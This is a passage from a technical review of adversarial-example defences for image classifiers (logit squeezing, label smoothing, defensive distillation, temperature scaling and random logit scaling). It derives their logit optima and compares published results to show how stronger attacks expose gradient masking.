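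The black-box argument is stronger. Someone who can't obtain the weights can't run AutoPGD on the network directly, and a defence that makes the search harder may deter an attacker with a limited number of queries. But the protection is modest, since SPSA already reduced accuracy to 23.4%, and a larger query budget could reduce it further. A black-box attacker can also train an ordinary network on similar data, attack that, and submit the results. The guidelines describe these transfer attacks as particularly successful against defences that rely on gradient masking, because the attacker never has to search the defended network's loss. SPSA and Square Attack aren't transfer attacks, so their results can't establish how well BLF would protect a network whose weights are secret.

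## Logit squeezing and label smoothing

Logit squeezing and label smoothing limit a network's logits through the training loss and leave its architecture unchanged. An attacker therefore has no output function to remove, and any gain in robustness has to come from the weights. Shafahi and colleagues reported gains comparable to those from adversarial training. On similar networks, however, attacks with more steps and restarts found adversarial examples for almost every image.

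### The losses and their notation

Logit squeezing adds a penalty on the length of the logit vector z. In the version that Kanai and colleagues analyse, the loss for one image is

L = −log pₜ + (λ/2)‖z‖²

where t is the true class, ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but softens the target. The true class gets 1 − α instead of 1, and each of the other K − 1 classes gets α/(K − 1) instead of 0. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9 and about 0.011.

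Clean logit pairing is closely related to logit squeezing. It takes two random training images, usually from different classes, and penalises the squared distance between their logit vectors. Over many random pairs, the average squared distance is twice the variance of the logits across images, so pairing discourages logits from varying between images. If the logits average zero over the training set, pairing has the same effect as a squared-norm penalty.

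The definitions of these losses vary between papers, so their constants aren't directly comparable. Shafahi and colleagues spread α over all K classes, including the true one, which makes the true target 1 − α + α/K. With ten classes, their α of 0.95 is equivalent to 0.855 in the notation above and gives targets of 0.145 for the true class and 0.095 for each other class. Their squeezing penalty is β‖Z‖, with an unsquared norm, where Z contains the logits of a whole training batch.

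### Deriving the finite optima

Label smoothing removes the zero targets that leave plain cross-entropy without a finite optimum. The derivative of the loss, pₖ − yₖ, now vanishes when each probability equals its target. Since the ratio pₜ/pₖ equals exp(zₜ − zₖ), the optimal gap is

zₜ − zₖ = ln[(1 − α)(K − 1)/α]

For ten classes and α = 0.1, this is ln 81, or about 4.4. Kanai and colleagues prove the equivalent result as Proposition 1. The formula fixes only the gaps between logits, so the proposition must assume that at least one logit is finite. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, likewise point out that label smoothing allows very large logits as long as the probabilities stay smooth.

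Substituting log pₖ = log pₜ − (zₜ − zₖ) into the smoothed loss gives another way to read it:

L = −log pₜ + α · (average logit gap)

where the average runs over the wrong classes. Label smoothing is thus ordinary cross-entropy plus a linear penalty on the gap. The reward for widening the gap fades almost exponentially, while the penalty keeps the same slope, so the two balance at a finite point.

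For squeezing, setting the derivative pₖ − yₖ + λzₖ to zero gives Proposition 2:

zₜ = (1 − pₜ)/λ, and zₖ = −pₖ/λ for each wrong class

No logit can therefore exceed 1/λ in magnitude. (The preprint prints the norm without its square in this proposition, but the proof uses the derivative of the squared norm.) At the optimum the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, so the gap is

m = K(1 − pₜ) / ((K − 1)λ)

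Because pₜ depends on m, this equation needs a numerical solution. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the true logit is 1.34 and the others are −0.15, which gives a gap of about 1.5 and a probability of only 0.33 for the true class. Other settings for ten classes give:

| Method | Constant | Probability of true class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | α = 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Label smoothing | α = 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.39 |
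| Label smoothing | α = 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Label smoothing | α = 0.855 | 0.145 | 0.42 |
| Logit squeezing | λ = 0.01 | 0.95 | 5.21 |
| Logit squeezing | λ = 0.05 | 0.83 | 3.78 |
| Logit squeezing | λ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.49 |

Trained networks can come close to these values. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.75, for which the formula predicts a gap of 1.10. The network's logits spanned roughly 1.2, compared with about 20 without smoothing.

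The unsquared penalty of Shafahi and colleagues, by contrast, can make the optimal logits exactly zero. When all logits are zero and there are ten classes, the gradient of cross-entropy has a length of 0.95 per image, or 0.95√B for a batch of B images. The penalty's gradient has a length of β, however small the logits are. If β exceeds 0.95√B, the total loss is lowest when all logits are zero. With batches of 50 images, the threshold would be about 6.7. This may explain why, on MNIST, their accuracy on clean images was 99.2% with β = 5 but 12.9% with β = 10 after the same number of training steps. They note that training often broke down with large β but rarely with large α.

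### How a control experiment became a defence

Label smoothing began as a way to reduce overfitting and overconfidence. In 2016 Warde-Farley and Goodfellow found that it also makes networks slightly more robust, and used it as a low-compute replacement for defensive distillation.

Logit squeezing came out of an ablation study that Kannan and colleagues ran while developing adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits. To see how much the pairing loss contributed by itself, they paired random clean images instead, and were surprised that the network resisted PGD well. They suspected that pairing worked by making the logits smaller, so they penalised the logits' norm directly, which did slightly better on MNIST.

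Their best results with clean pairing relied on adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and they also used noise with squeezing. On MNIST, a squeezed network kept 86.4% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from one starting point, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Training with noise alone kept about 25%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, clean pairing kept 39.1% and adversarial training kept 44.4%.

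Summers and Dinneen argued that adversarial logit pairing itself works partly by squeezing. If a and b are the logit vectors of the clean and adversarial images, the pairing loss expands to

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖²

and the first and last terms are squared-norm penalties. They tested the idea by adding squeezing to adversarial training, which recovered slightly more than half of the improvement that pairing gave under 10-step PGD.

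They then combined adversarial training with a separate pairing term, a squared-norm penalty, label smoothing and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 (just under 8/255), the combination kept 51.1% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, compared with 45.2% for adversarial training alone. Under SPSA the lead shrank to 2.5 points (47.9% against 45.4%), and they concluded that the combination probably masks gradients to some extent. Some of the remaining lead could be chance, because it was measured on a sample of 1,000 images. The combination also reduced clean accuracy from 75.8% to 68.5%.

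### Combining the penalties with Gaussian noise

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether these penalties could replace adversarial training. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, a 40-step PGD attack reduced every network trained with smoothing or squeezing alone to 0% accuracy. Networks trained with noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5, kept about 11%. Combining noise with squeezing raised accuracy to 79.1%, and combining it with strong smoothing raised it to 83.6% after two million training steps. Adversarial training reached 93.2%.

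They explain the interaction with their first-order distance formula, which divides the logit gap by the gradient gap. Smoothing alone reduced the gradient gap, but it also collapsed the logit gap, so the estimated distance to the decision boundary fell slightly. Adding noise shrank the gradient gap much further. They interpret this to mean that the penalties shape the network only at the training images, while noise extends the effect to the surrounding inputs that an attacker uses. Squeezing with noise even increased the logit gaps on test images, so smaller logit gaps can't explain its apparent robustness.

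On CIFAR-10 they trained wide residual networks and compared them with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The limit was 8/255, and the noise levels below are standard deviations on the 0–255 pixel scale:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 20-step PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |
| Squeezing, β = 10, noise 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
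| Squeezing, β = 10, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Smoothing, their α = 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Smoothing, their α = 0.8, noise 30 | 90.23% | 43.51% | 42.96% |

Logit squeezing beat adversarial training on all three measures. The paper reports that training the squeezed networks for 160,000 steps took about a quarter of the computation of adversarial training.

The results for smoothing depend heavily on the attacker's loss. The network with α = 0.95 looks like the most robust of the five under cross-entropy, but its accuracy drops another 13 points under the margin loss, making it the least robust. One possible reason for this difference is that smoothing, like BLF, evens out the probabilities of the nine wrong classes and so spreads the cross-entropy gradient across them. None of the smoothed networks beat adversarial training under both losses.

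Shafahi and colleagues also ran longer attacks on the squeezed network with noise 30. With the margin loss, its accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. They acknowledge that the squeezed network is less robust than the adversarially trained one against such strong attacks. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.1 points.

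To check for gradient masking, they ran PGD with no limit on pixel changes, which reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to zero. But at a limit of 50/255, more than six times the usual one, accuracy was still 14.5% after 30 steps. A limit that large should allow an attacker to fool almost any classifier, so the attack was probably missing adversarial examples. They also ran up to nine restarts, which lowered accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%, but these used cross-entropy, the less effective loss for this network.

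On CIFAR-100, a network trained with squeezing and noise kept 26.0% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD, while an adversarially trained network kept 16.5%. The setup favours squeezing, because the adversarial training used only two PGD steps and the attacks used only the cross-entropy loss. When the attack was lengthened from 7 to 200 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell by 11 points and the adversarially trained network's by less than 4.

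### Longer attacks and more restarts

Summers and Dinneen showed that a short attack can overstate the robustness of networks trained with label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with smoothing and no noise kept 41.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, close to the 46.1% of an adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was 11 points higher. Its accuracy fell to 34.4% under 20 steps of PGD, 7.2% under 1,000 steps, and 8.9% under SPSA. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, 20 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of networks trained with smoothing to 0.2% and 1.3%, respectively.

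Mosbach and colleagues tested squeezing and clean pairing with noise. Kannan and colleagues had not released their networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained new ones. They searched for the most effective step size and number of steps for PGD, then restarted the attack many times:

| Dataset and limit | Training | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
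| MNIST, 0.3 | Squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The attacks in the last column used 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Plots of the loss around individual images showed many separate peaks, where an attack that follows the gradient can get stuck. On some images, PGD succeeded from only a few starting points. If one start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, a single attempt will almost always fail, but 10,000 attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of finding one.

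On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared considerably more robust than adversarial training under the default attack, but it was less robust under the strongest attack. Because the same attacks were used on both networks, this reversal is better evidence against squeezing than its low final accuracy.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The MNIST experiments of Shafahi and Mosbach are similar enough to compare. Both used a perturbation limit of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both started with a 40-step attack, which left accuracy at 79.1% for Shafahi and 70.6% for Mosbach. Shafahi and colleagues did not report a longer attack or more restarts on MNIST, so the 79.1% is weak evidence of their network's robustness.

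The CIFAR-10 experiments differ much more:

| | Shafahi and colleagues | Mosbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | ResNet, 20 layers |
| Noise on the 0–255 scale | 30 | About 15 |
| Clean accuracy | 90.5% | 81.7% |
| Perturbation limit | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Strongest attack on squeezing | 1,000 steps, one start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
| Accuracy under that attack | 40.9% | 1.7% |

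Doubling the perturbation limit makes defence far harder, and even adversarial training kept only 6.7% accuracy at 16/255. The 1.7% result therefore doesn't refute the 40.9% result. A wider network with more noise may have been more robust at 8/255, but 40.9% is only an upper bound on its accuracy, because none of these studies combined the margin loss with many restarts on that network.

Kanai and colleagues tested both methods at 8/255 with stronger attacks, but without noise. Targeted AutoPGD reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both squeezing and smoothing on two CIFAR-10 architectures. A wide residual network with squeezing kept 42.1% accuracy under SPSA, a weaker attack, but 0.0% under AutoPGD with cross-entropy. These results rule out squeezing or smoothing alone as a defence at this limit, but the versions with noise still need the same test.

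Some evidence suggests a small real benefit on MNIST. With perturbations limited to 0.15, half the usual limit, a small network's accuracy under targeted AutoPGD with five restarts was 44.2% after standard training, 49.7% with squeezing and 61.7% with smoothing. A larger network scored 27.7%, 39.8% and 37.9%, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Mosbach's results suggest that five restarts may be far too few for networks like these.

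Both methods did better when the attacker had to use a different network. Summers and Dinneen transferred 10-step PGD examples from five independently trained CIFAR-10 networks, and the smoothed network kept at least 66.7% accuracy against each of them. A standard network fell to 26.8% against examples from another standard network. When the source was a smoothed network, extending the attack to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 60.8%. Shafahi and colleagues also found their networks more accurate than adversarially trained ones against transferred examples. Masked gradients should not stop a transfer attack, so smoothing evidently changes which perturbations fool the network. This offers some protection while the weights stay secret, but an attacker who has them can reduce accuracy to 7.2% with a long direct attack.

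### The centred-logit variance penalty of 2026

A recent version of squeezing appears in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), which adds a logit penalty to the ConjMask masking procedure. The penalty is proportional to the variance of an image's K logits around their own mean z̄:

(1/K) Σₖ (zₖ − z̄)²

Subtracting the mean means that adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the penalty. The new penalty is essentially squared-norm squeezing. The optimal logits under ordinary squeezing already sum to zero, so for a single image the two penalties have the same optimal gap once their constants match.

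Training starts from a network already trained on clean images. For each image that the network misclassifies or is unsure about, ConjMask finds the pixels where the product of the normalised pixel value and the normalised loss gradient is largest, and blends them with random values. The network then trains on the masked images. From the second pass through the data, the variance penalty applies to both the original and masked images. A third loss term, which starts later, brings the prediction for the masked image closer to that for a uniform image of the same average brightness. A uniform image contains no information about the class, so this term probably lowers confidence too.

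For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask with both extra terms | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |

The extra terms raised accuracy under the DLR loss by 42 points, to slightly above that of TRADES, and clean accuracy was 13 points higher than with TRADES. But they cut accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy by 40 points. An attacker can choose either loss, so robust accuracy is at most 36.9%, compared with 42.3% for TRADES. The corresponding figures are 14.6% and 32.5% for a small vision transformer, and 21.9% and 28.1% for EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. The TRADES baseline is fairly weak, since the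 ResNet-18 that Kanai and colleagues trained with TRADES kept 49.9% accuracy under targeted AutoPGD.

Accuracy under plain PGD and AutoPGD also differs by 26 points for the ResNet-18 with both extra terms, although both attacks maximise the same loss. For TRADES the difference is 0.2 points. The larger gap suggests that the loss surface obstructs the weaker search, as it did for Mosbach's squeezed networks, and that a stronger attack might lower the accuracy further.

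The paper's three attacks are all untargeted, and it states that it does not claim a full AutoAttack evaluation. It presents the training method as a test of its theory, not as a complete defence. It never tests the variance penalty without ConjMask or without the third loss term, so the 42-point gain under DLR can't be attributed to smaller logits alone.

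## Temperature and the scale of the logits

Logit squeezing and label smoothing penalize large logits during training. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ before softmax doesn't limit them, because the network can learn to make them τ times larger. If the developer then removes the temperature, the large logits remain and standard attacks can fail for purely numerical reasons. Defensive distillation, the best-known defence of this kind, seemed to stop almost every attack until Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature again before running the attacks.

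### Why rescaling is not bounding

With a temperature, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/τ)

Like any positive rescaling, temperature doesn't change the order of the classes or move the decision boundary. At τ = 10, the cat photograph's probabilities change from 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 to 0.378, 0.342 and 0.280, but cat still ranks first.

Like a temperature, tanh preserves the order of the classes, but it also caps the network's confidence whatever the pre-logits are. A temperature imposes no cap, because the network can cancel a temperature τ exactly by multiplying every logit by τ. Cross-entropy with one-hot targets therefore still has no finite optimum, and training keeps widening the gaps between the logits.

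A high temperature makes very large logit gaps easier to reach. In a simplified setting with ten classes, where gradient descent moves the logits of a single example directly, reaching a gap of 250 at τ = 1 would take about 4 × 10¹⁰⁷ units of training time, because the loss becomes almost flat long before that. At τ = 50 it would take about 48,000 units, because softmax receives a gap of only 5 and the gradient is still substantial.

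### How the gradient becomes zero

Suppose a developer trains a ten-class network at τ = 50 and uses it at τ = 1:

1. During training, softmax receives a gap of 5 between the true class and each rival, which gives the true class a probability of 0.943.
2. The gap between the network's own logits is 50 times larger, or 250.
3. At τ = 1, softmax receives the full gap, and each rival's probability falls to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹.
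4. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores each rival's probability as zero and the true class's as 1.
5. Every derivative pₖ − yₖ is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to the image. FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow.

The gradient disappears in two stages. Barron and colleagues point out that the true class's derivative rounds to zero first, because it comes from subtracting two numbers that are almost equal. The rivals' derivatives remain accurate until the exponentials themselves become too small to store, at a gap of about 104. With a gap of 5 during training, the result depends on the temperature as follows:

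| Training temperature | Gap at τ = 1 | Each rival's probability | Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.006 | Accurate |
| 10 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | True class's part is zero, rivals' parts remain |
| 30 | 150 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | Zero |
| 50 | 250 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | Zero |
| 100 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | Zero |

An attacker can avoid these vanishing gradients in several ways. Dividing the logits by the training temperature restores the gradient the network had during training. Using 64-bit arithmetic keeps the derivatives for the other classes above zero up to a logit gap of about 745. The attacker can also use the margin loss, which contains no exponentials. Croce and Hein note, however, that this loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations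 for Adversarial Attacks* derives a scaling factor that minimises the numerical error, and reports stronger attacks with this factor than with cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR.

A targeted attack needs no correction, because its gradient stays strong even when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, unless saturated tanh or sigmoid outputs suppress that gradient.

### Defensive distillation

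Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. The developer trains the first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. The second network learns from those probabilities at the same temperature and then classifies new images at τ = 1.

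They expected the recorded probabilities to help because they contain more information than a label. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. They suspected that the weights would retain this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said that this needed further analysis. The argument is weak because it assumes fixed logits, and training at a high temperature makes the logits grow.

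Their attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes a few pixels by a large amount to reach a chosen class. They allowed it to alter up to 112 input values and tried all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images:

| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, τ = 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, τ = 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
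| Distillation, τ = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, τ = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. At τ = 20 it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Distillation without a raised temperature (the row for τ = 1) had little effect, which suggests that the extra information in the probabilities was not what stopped the attack.

Other measurements by Papernot and colleagues point to saturation. At τ = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother network, but they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't store numbers that small at full precision. At τ = 20, they measured an average confidence of 81.06% on CIFAR-10, counting misclassified images as zero. Since the accuracy was 81.39%, the network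 must have given nearly every correctly classified image a probability close to 1.

They also argued that attackers who knew about the defence would have no clear way to use that knowledge. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted FGSM.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the logits of an MNIST network distilled at τ = 100. Their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. This 83-fold increase is close to the hundredfold one expected from the temperature.

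Carlini and Wagner modified the JSMA attack to work against a distilled network. They divided the logits by 100 before applying softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images on the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They cautioned that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to the distilled network.

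Computing JSMA's gradients from the logits avoids softmax, but that version also failed against distillation. It weights all logit changes equally, so it may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has almost no chance of becoming the prediction. The larger logits of a distilled network make these irrelevant changes larger too.

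Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed with three new targeted attacks, all of which use the margin loss. Each minimises a different measure of the perturbation, and all three succeeded on every image against networks distilled at τ = 100. For randomly chosen target classes, Carlini and Wagner report these average perturbations:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
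|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | Largest change | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation added almost no value. This fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 ones, where two of the three distances grew by about 80%, though the average largest change of 0.023 is still below the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031. On MNIST, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average Euclidean distance across networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, although JSMA's success rate fell steeply over the same range.

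They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and required the wrong class to lead by a set margin in the logits. With a margin of 40, nearly all of these examples also fooled the distilled network. A margin of 20 was enough to fool a second ordinary network, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but didn't prevent it.

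Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the logits by the temperature did not make FGSM effective against distillation. Stronger attacks succeeded on every image, so FGSM's failure does not show that the network was robust.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a later version of defensive distillation addressed the numerical instabilities of the first, and describes the method as an example of gradient masking. The same problem has since appeared in language models. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that badly calibrated confidence, whether deliberate or accidental, can make these models look robust. Attackers can remove the effect by adjusting the temperature, so the researchers recommend adjusting it in every evaluation. They also describe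 a way of scaling the temperature during training that does improve robustness.

### High temperature with ordinary labels

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, dropped the first network and its recorded probabilities. They trained image classifiers on ordinary labels at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then tested them at τ = 1 with a limit of 8/255. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

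| Training temperature | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At τ = 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Xuan and colleagues say that the results reflect the network's true sensitivity because attacking at τ = 1 leaves the gradients unattenuated, but the derivation above implies that attacking at τ = 1 shrinks them. For a network trained at τ = 50 with a scaled gap of 5, each rival's logit has a derivative of about 0.0001 when the attack uses the training temperature. At τ = 1, the derivative falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

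The jump between τ = 10 and τ = 30 also fits this explanation. With a scaled gap of 5, the gradient should vanish at a training temperature of about 21. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet jumped at a lower temperature, from 0% at τ = 1 to 89.07% at τ = 10. This would also fit if its scaled gaps were roughly twice as large, but the paper doesn't report them. Repeating PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would test the explanation directly and take little compute.

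Xuan and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that high temperatures place an image's internal features at similar distances from all the wrong classes. An untargeted attack would be pulled towards many classes and make little progress towards any of them. But removing the temperature magnifies small differences between those classes. If the scaled logits of two wrong classes differ by 0.1 at τ = 50, their raw logits differ by 5, and the attack gives one class about 148 times the weight of the other. Xuan and colleagues also list small gradients as a cause of the robustness, which contradicts their statement that the gradients are not attenuated.

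They concede that the networks have no robustness against targeted attacks, whose gradients don't vanish. They also don't count DLR as an untargeted attack, because it concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class. That distinction doesn't protect the classifier, since an attacker who wants any mistake can pick a target.

The defended network's 37.32% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is much lower than its accuracy under PGD, but it probably still overstates its robustness. The same attack left 19.19% accuracy on the undefended network, trained at τ = 1, whereas PGD reduced that network's accuracy to zero. Since the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on about a fifth of the images even without a defence, it can't establish that the defended network is robust.

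Xuan and colleagues also ran a preliminary trial with adversarial training. Their loss sums the cross-entropy on clean and adversarial images, and applies the temperature only to the clean term. Raising the temperature from 1 to 70 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 42.6% to 49.2% and reduced clean accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. This gain is more plausible, because the adversarial term penalises confident mistakes at τ = 1, which discourages very large logits.

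But the temperature may have helped only by weakening the clean term. The derivative of that term is (pₖ − yₖ)/τ, which at τ = 70 is at most 1/70, so training relies almost entirely on the adversarial images. At τ = 0.5, where the clean term has more weight, clean accuracy was higher (89.0%) and accuracy under PGD was lower (35.9%). The result at τ = 10 doesn't fit this pattern, since both accuracies were lower than at τ = 1. Training without the clean term would show whether the temperature has any other benefit. Testing with a stronger attack than PGD would show how much of the gain is real.

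### Random Logit Scaling

Changing the scale can still hinder an attacker who sees only the classifier's scores. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all the logits by a random positive number m for each query. They draw m uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The defence does not reduce accuracy, because the predicted class never changes, and it requires no retraining.

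In the threat model, the attacker can't see the weights but receives the scaled logits and may send up to 10,000 queries per image. The attacker also knows how the defence works, but not the value of m for any query.

Suppose the cat photograph, with a true gap of 1 over dog, happens to get m = 8, so the attacker sees a gap of 8. If the next query makes a useless change to the pixels and gets m = 2, the gap appears to fall to 2, and Square Attack keeps the change. Once a query gets m close to 0.5, almost no later query can look better unless it changes the predicted class. This may be why extra queries helped so little. With the wider range, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose only from 44.5% after 1,000 queries to 46.2% after 10,000.

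The main experiments used a limit of 12.75/255 and compared the method with other randomised defences, including one that adds noise to the input. SignHunter is a score-based attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient:

| Defence | Loss of accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack success, CIFAR-10 | SignHunter success, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
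| Input noise (stronger setting) | 3.44 points | 79.0% | 60.3% | 75.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 18.8% | 59.6% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 17.9% | 48.5% |

However, confidence becomes less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one.

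Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages several queries for each image to cancel the randomness. When each average used 100 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 74.1% of images with the narrower range and 73.2% with the wider one.

But averaging is an inefficient way to remove m. A ratio of logit differences, such as the DLR loss, has the same value for every m, and an attacker who receives logits can compute it exactly from a single query. If the service returned probabilities instead, the attacker could use differences between their logarithms in the ratio, provided m was small enough to avoid rounding. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that their defence works against score-based attacks in general because it corrupts the scores, but it leaves these ratios intact. They themselves tailored an attack to AAA, a defence that distorts scores in a fixed pattern, and raised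 Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% by reversing the search direction whenever the search stalled.

The paper makes no claim about white-box attacks, and its method could not stop them. An attacker with the weights can leave out the random factor m and attack the original logits. Because m is always positive, it never changes the predicted class, so every adversarial example for the original network also fools the defended one. Black-box attacks that use only the predicted class are unaffected for the same reason.

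## Losses and output codes with finite targets

Training at a high temperature lets the logits grow because cross-entropy always falls as the gap between them widens. A developer can remove this incentive by changing the loss so that it is lowest when the outputs reach specified values. Two defences of this kind appeared to keep about 25% and 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but stronger attacks reduced these accuracies to below 0.5% and 5%.

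BLF also gives each pre-logit a finite target, 2.40 for the true class and −2.40 for the others, but holds it there only weakly. If the loss were instead half the squared distance between each pre-logit z and its target a, its derivative would be z − a, so the pull toward the target would grow with the error. A true-class pre-logit at 4 would have a derivative of 1.6, compared with about 0.03 for BLF with ten classes and γ = 1. A wrong-class pre-logit at 4 would have a derivative of 6.4, which would push it down, whereas BLF pushes it further up.

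Neither approach limits how fast the outputs change between the training images, which is what an attacker exploits.

### Squared error

The simplest fixed target is the one-hot vector. Squared error trains the true class's output towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the optimal gap between them is 1. This lowers clean accuracy only slightly. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) found that cross-entropy was only slightly better in computer vision and that squared error usually did better on language and speech.

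*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018), an early test of squared error's robustness, used attacks including the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues and reported an improvement over cross-entropy in all three of its evaluations. In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021), Hu, Wang and colleagues proved that if two classes lie a positive distance apart, a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error, keeps its decision boundary a positive distance from the data. That distance could still be far smaller than 8/255. They also tested deeper networks with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, and found that squared error did better than cross-entropy but remained far from robust.

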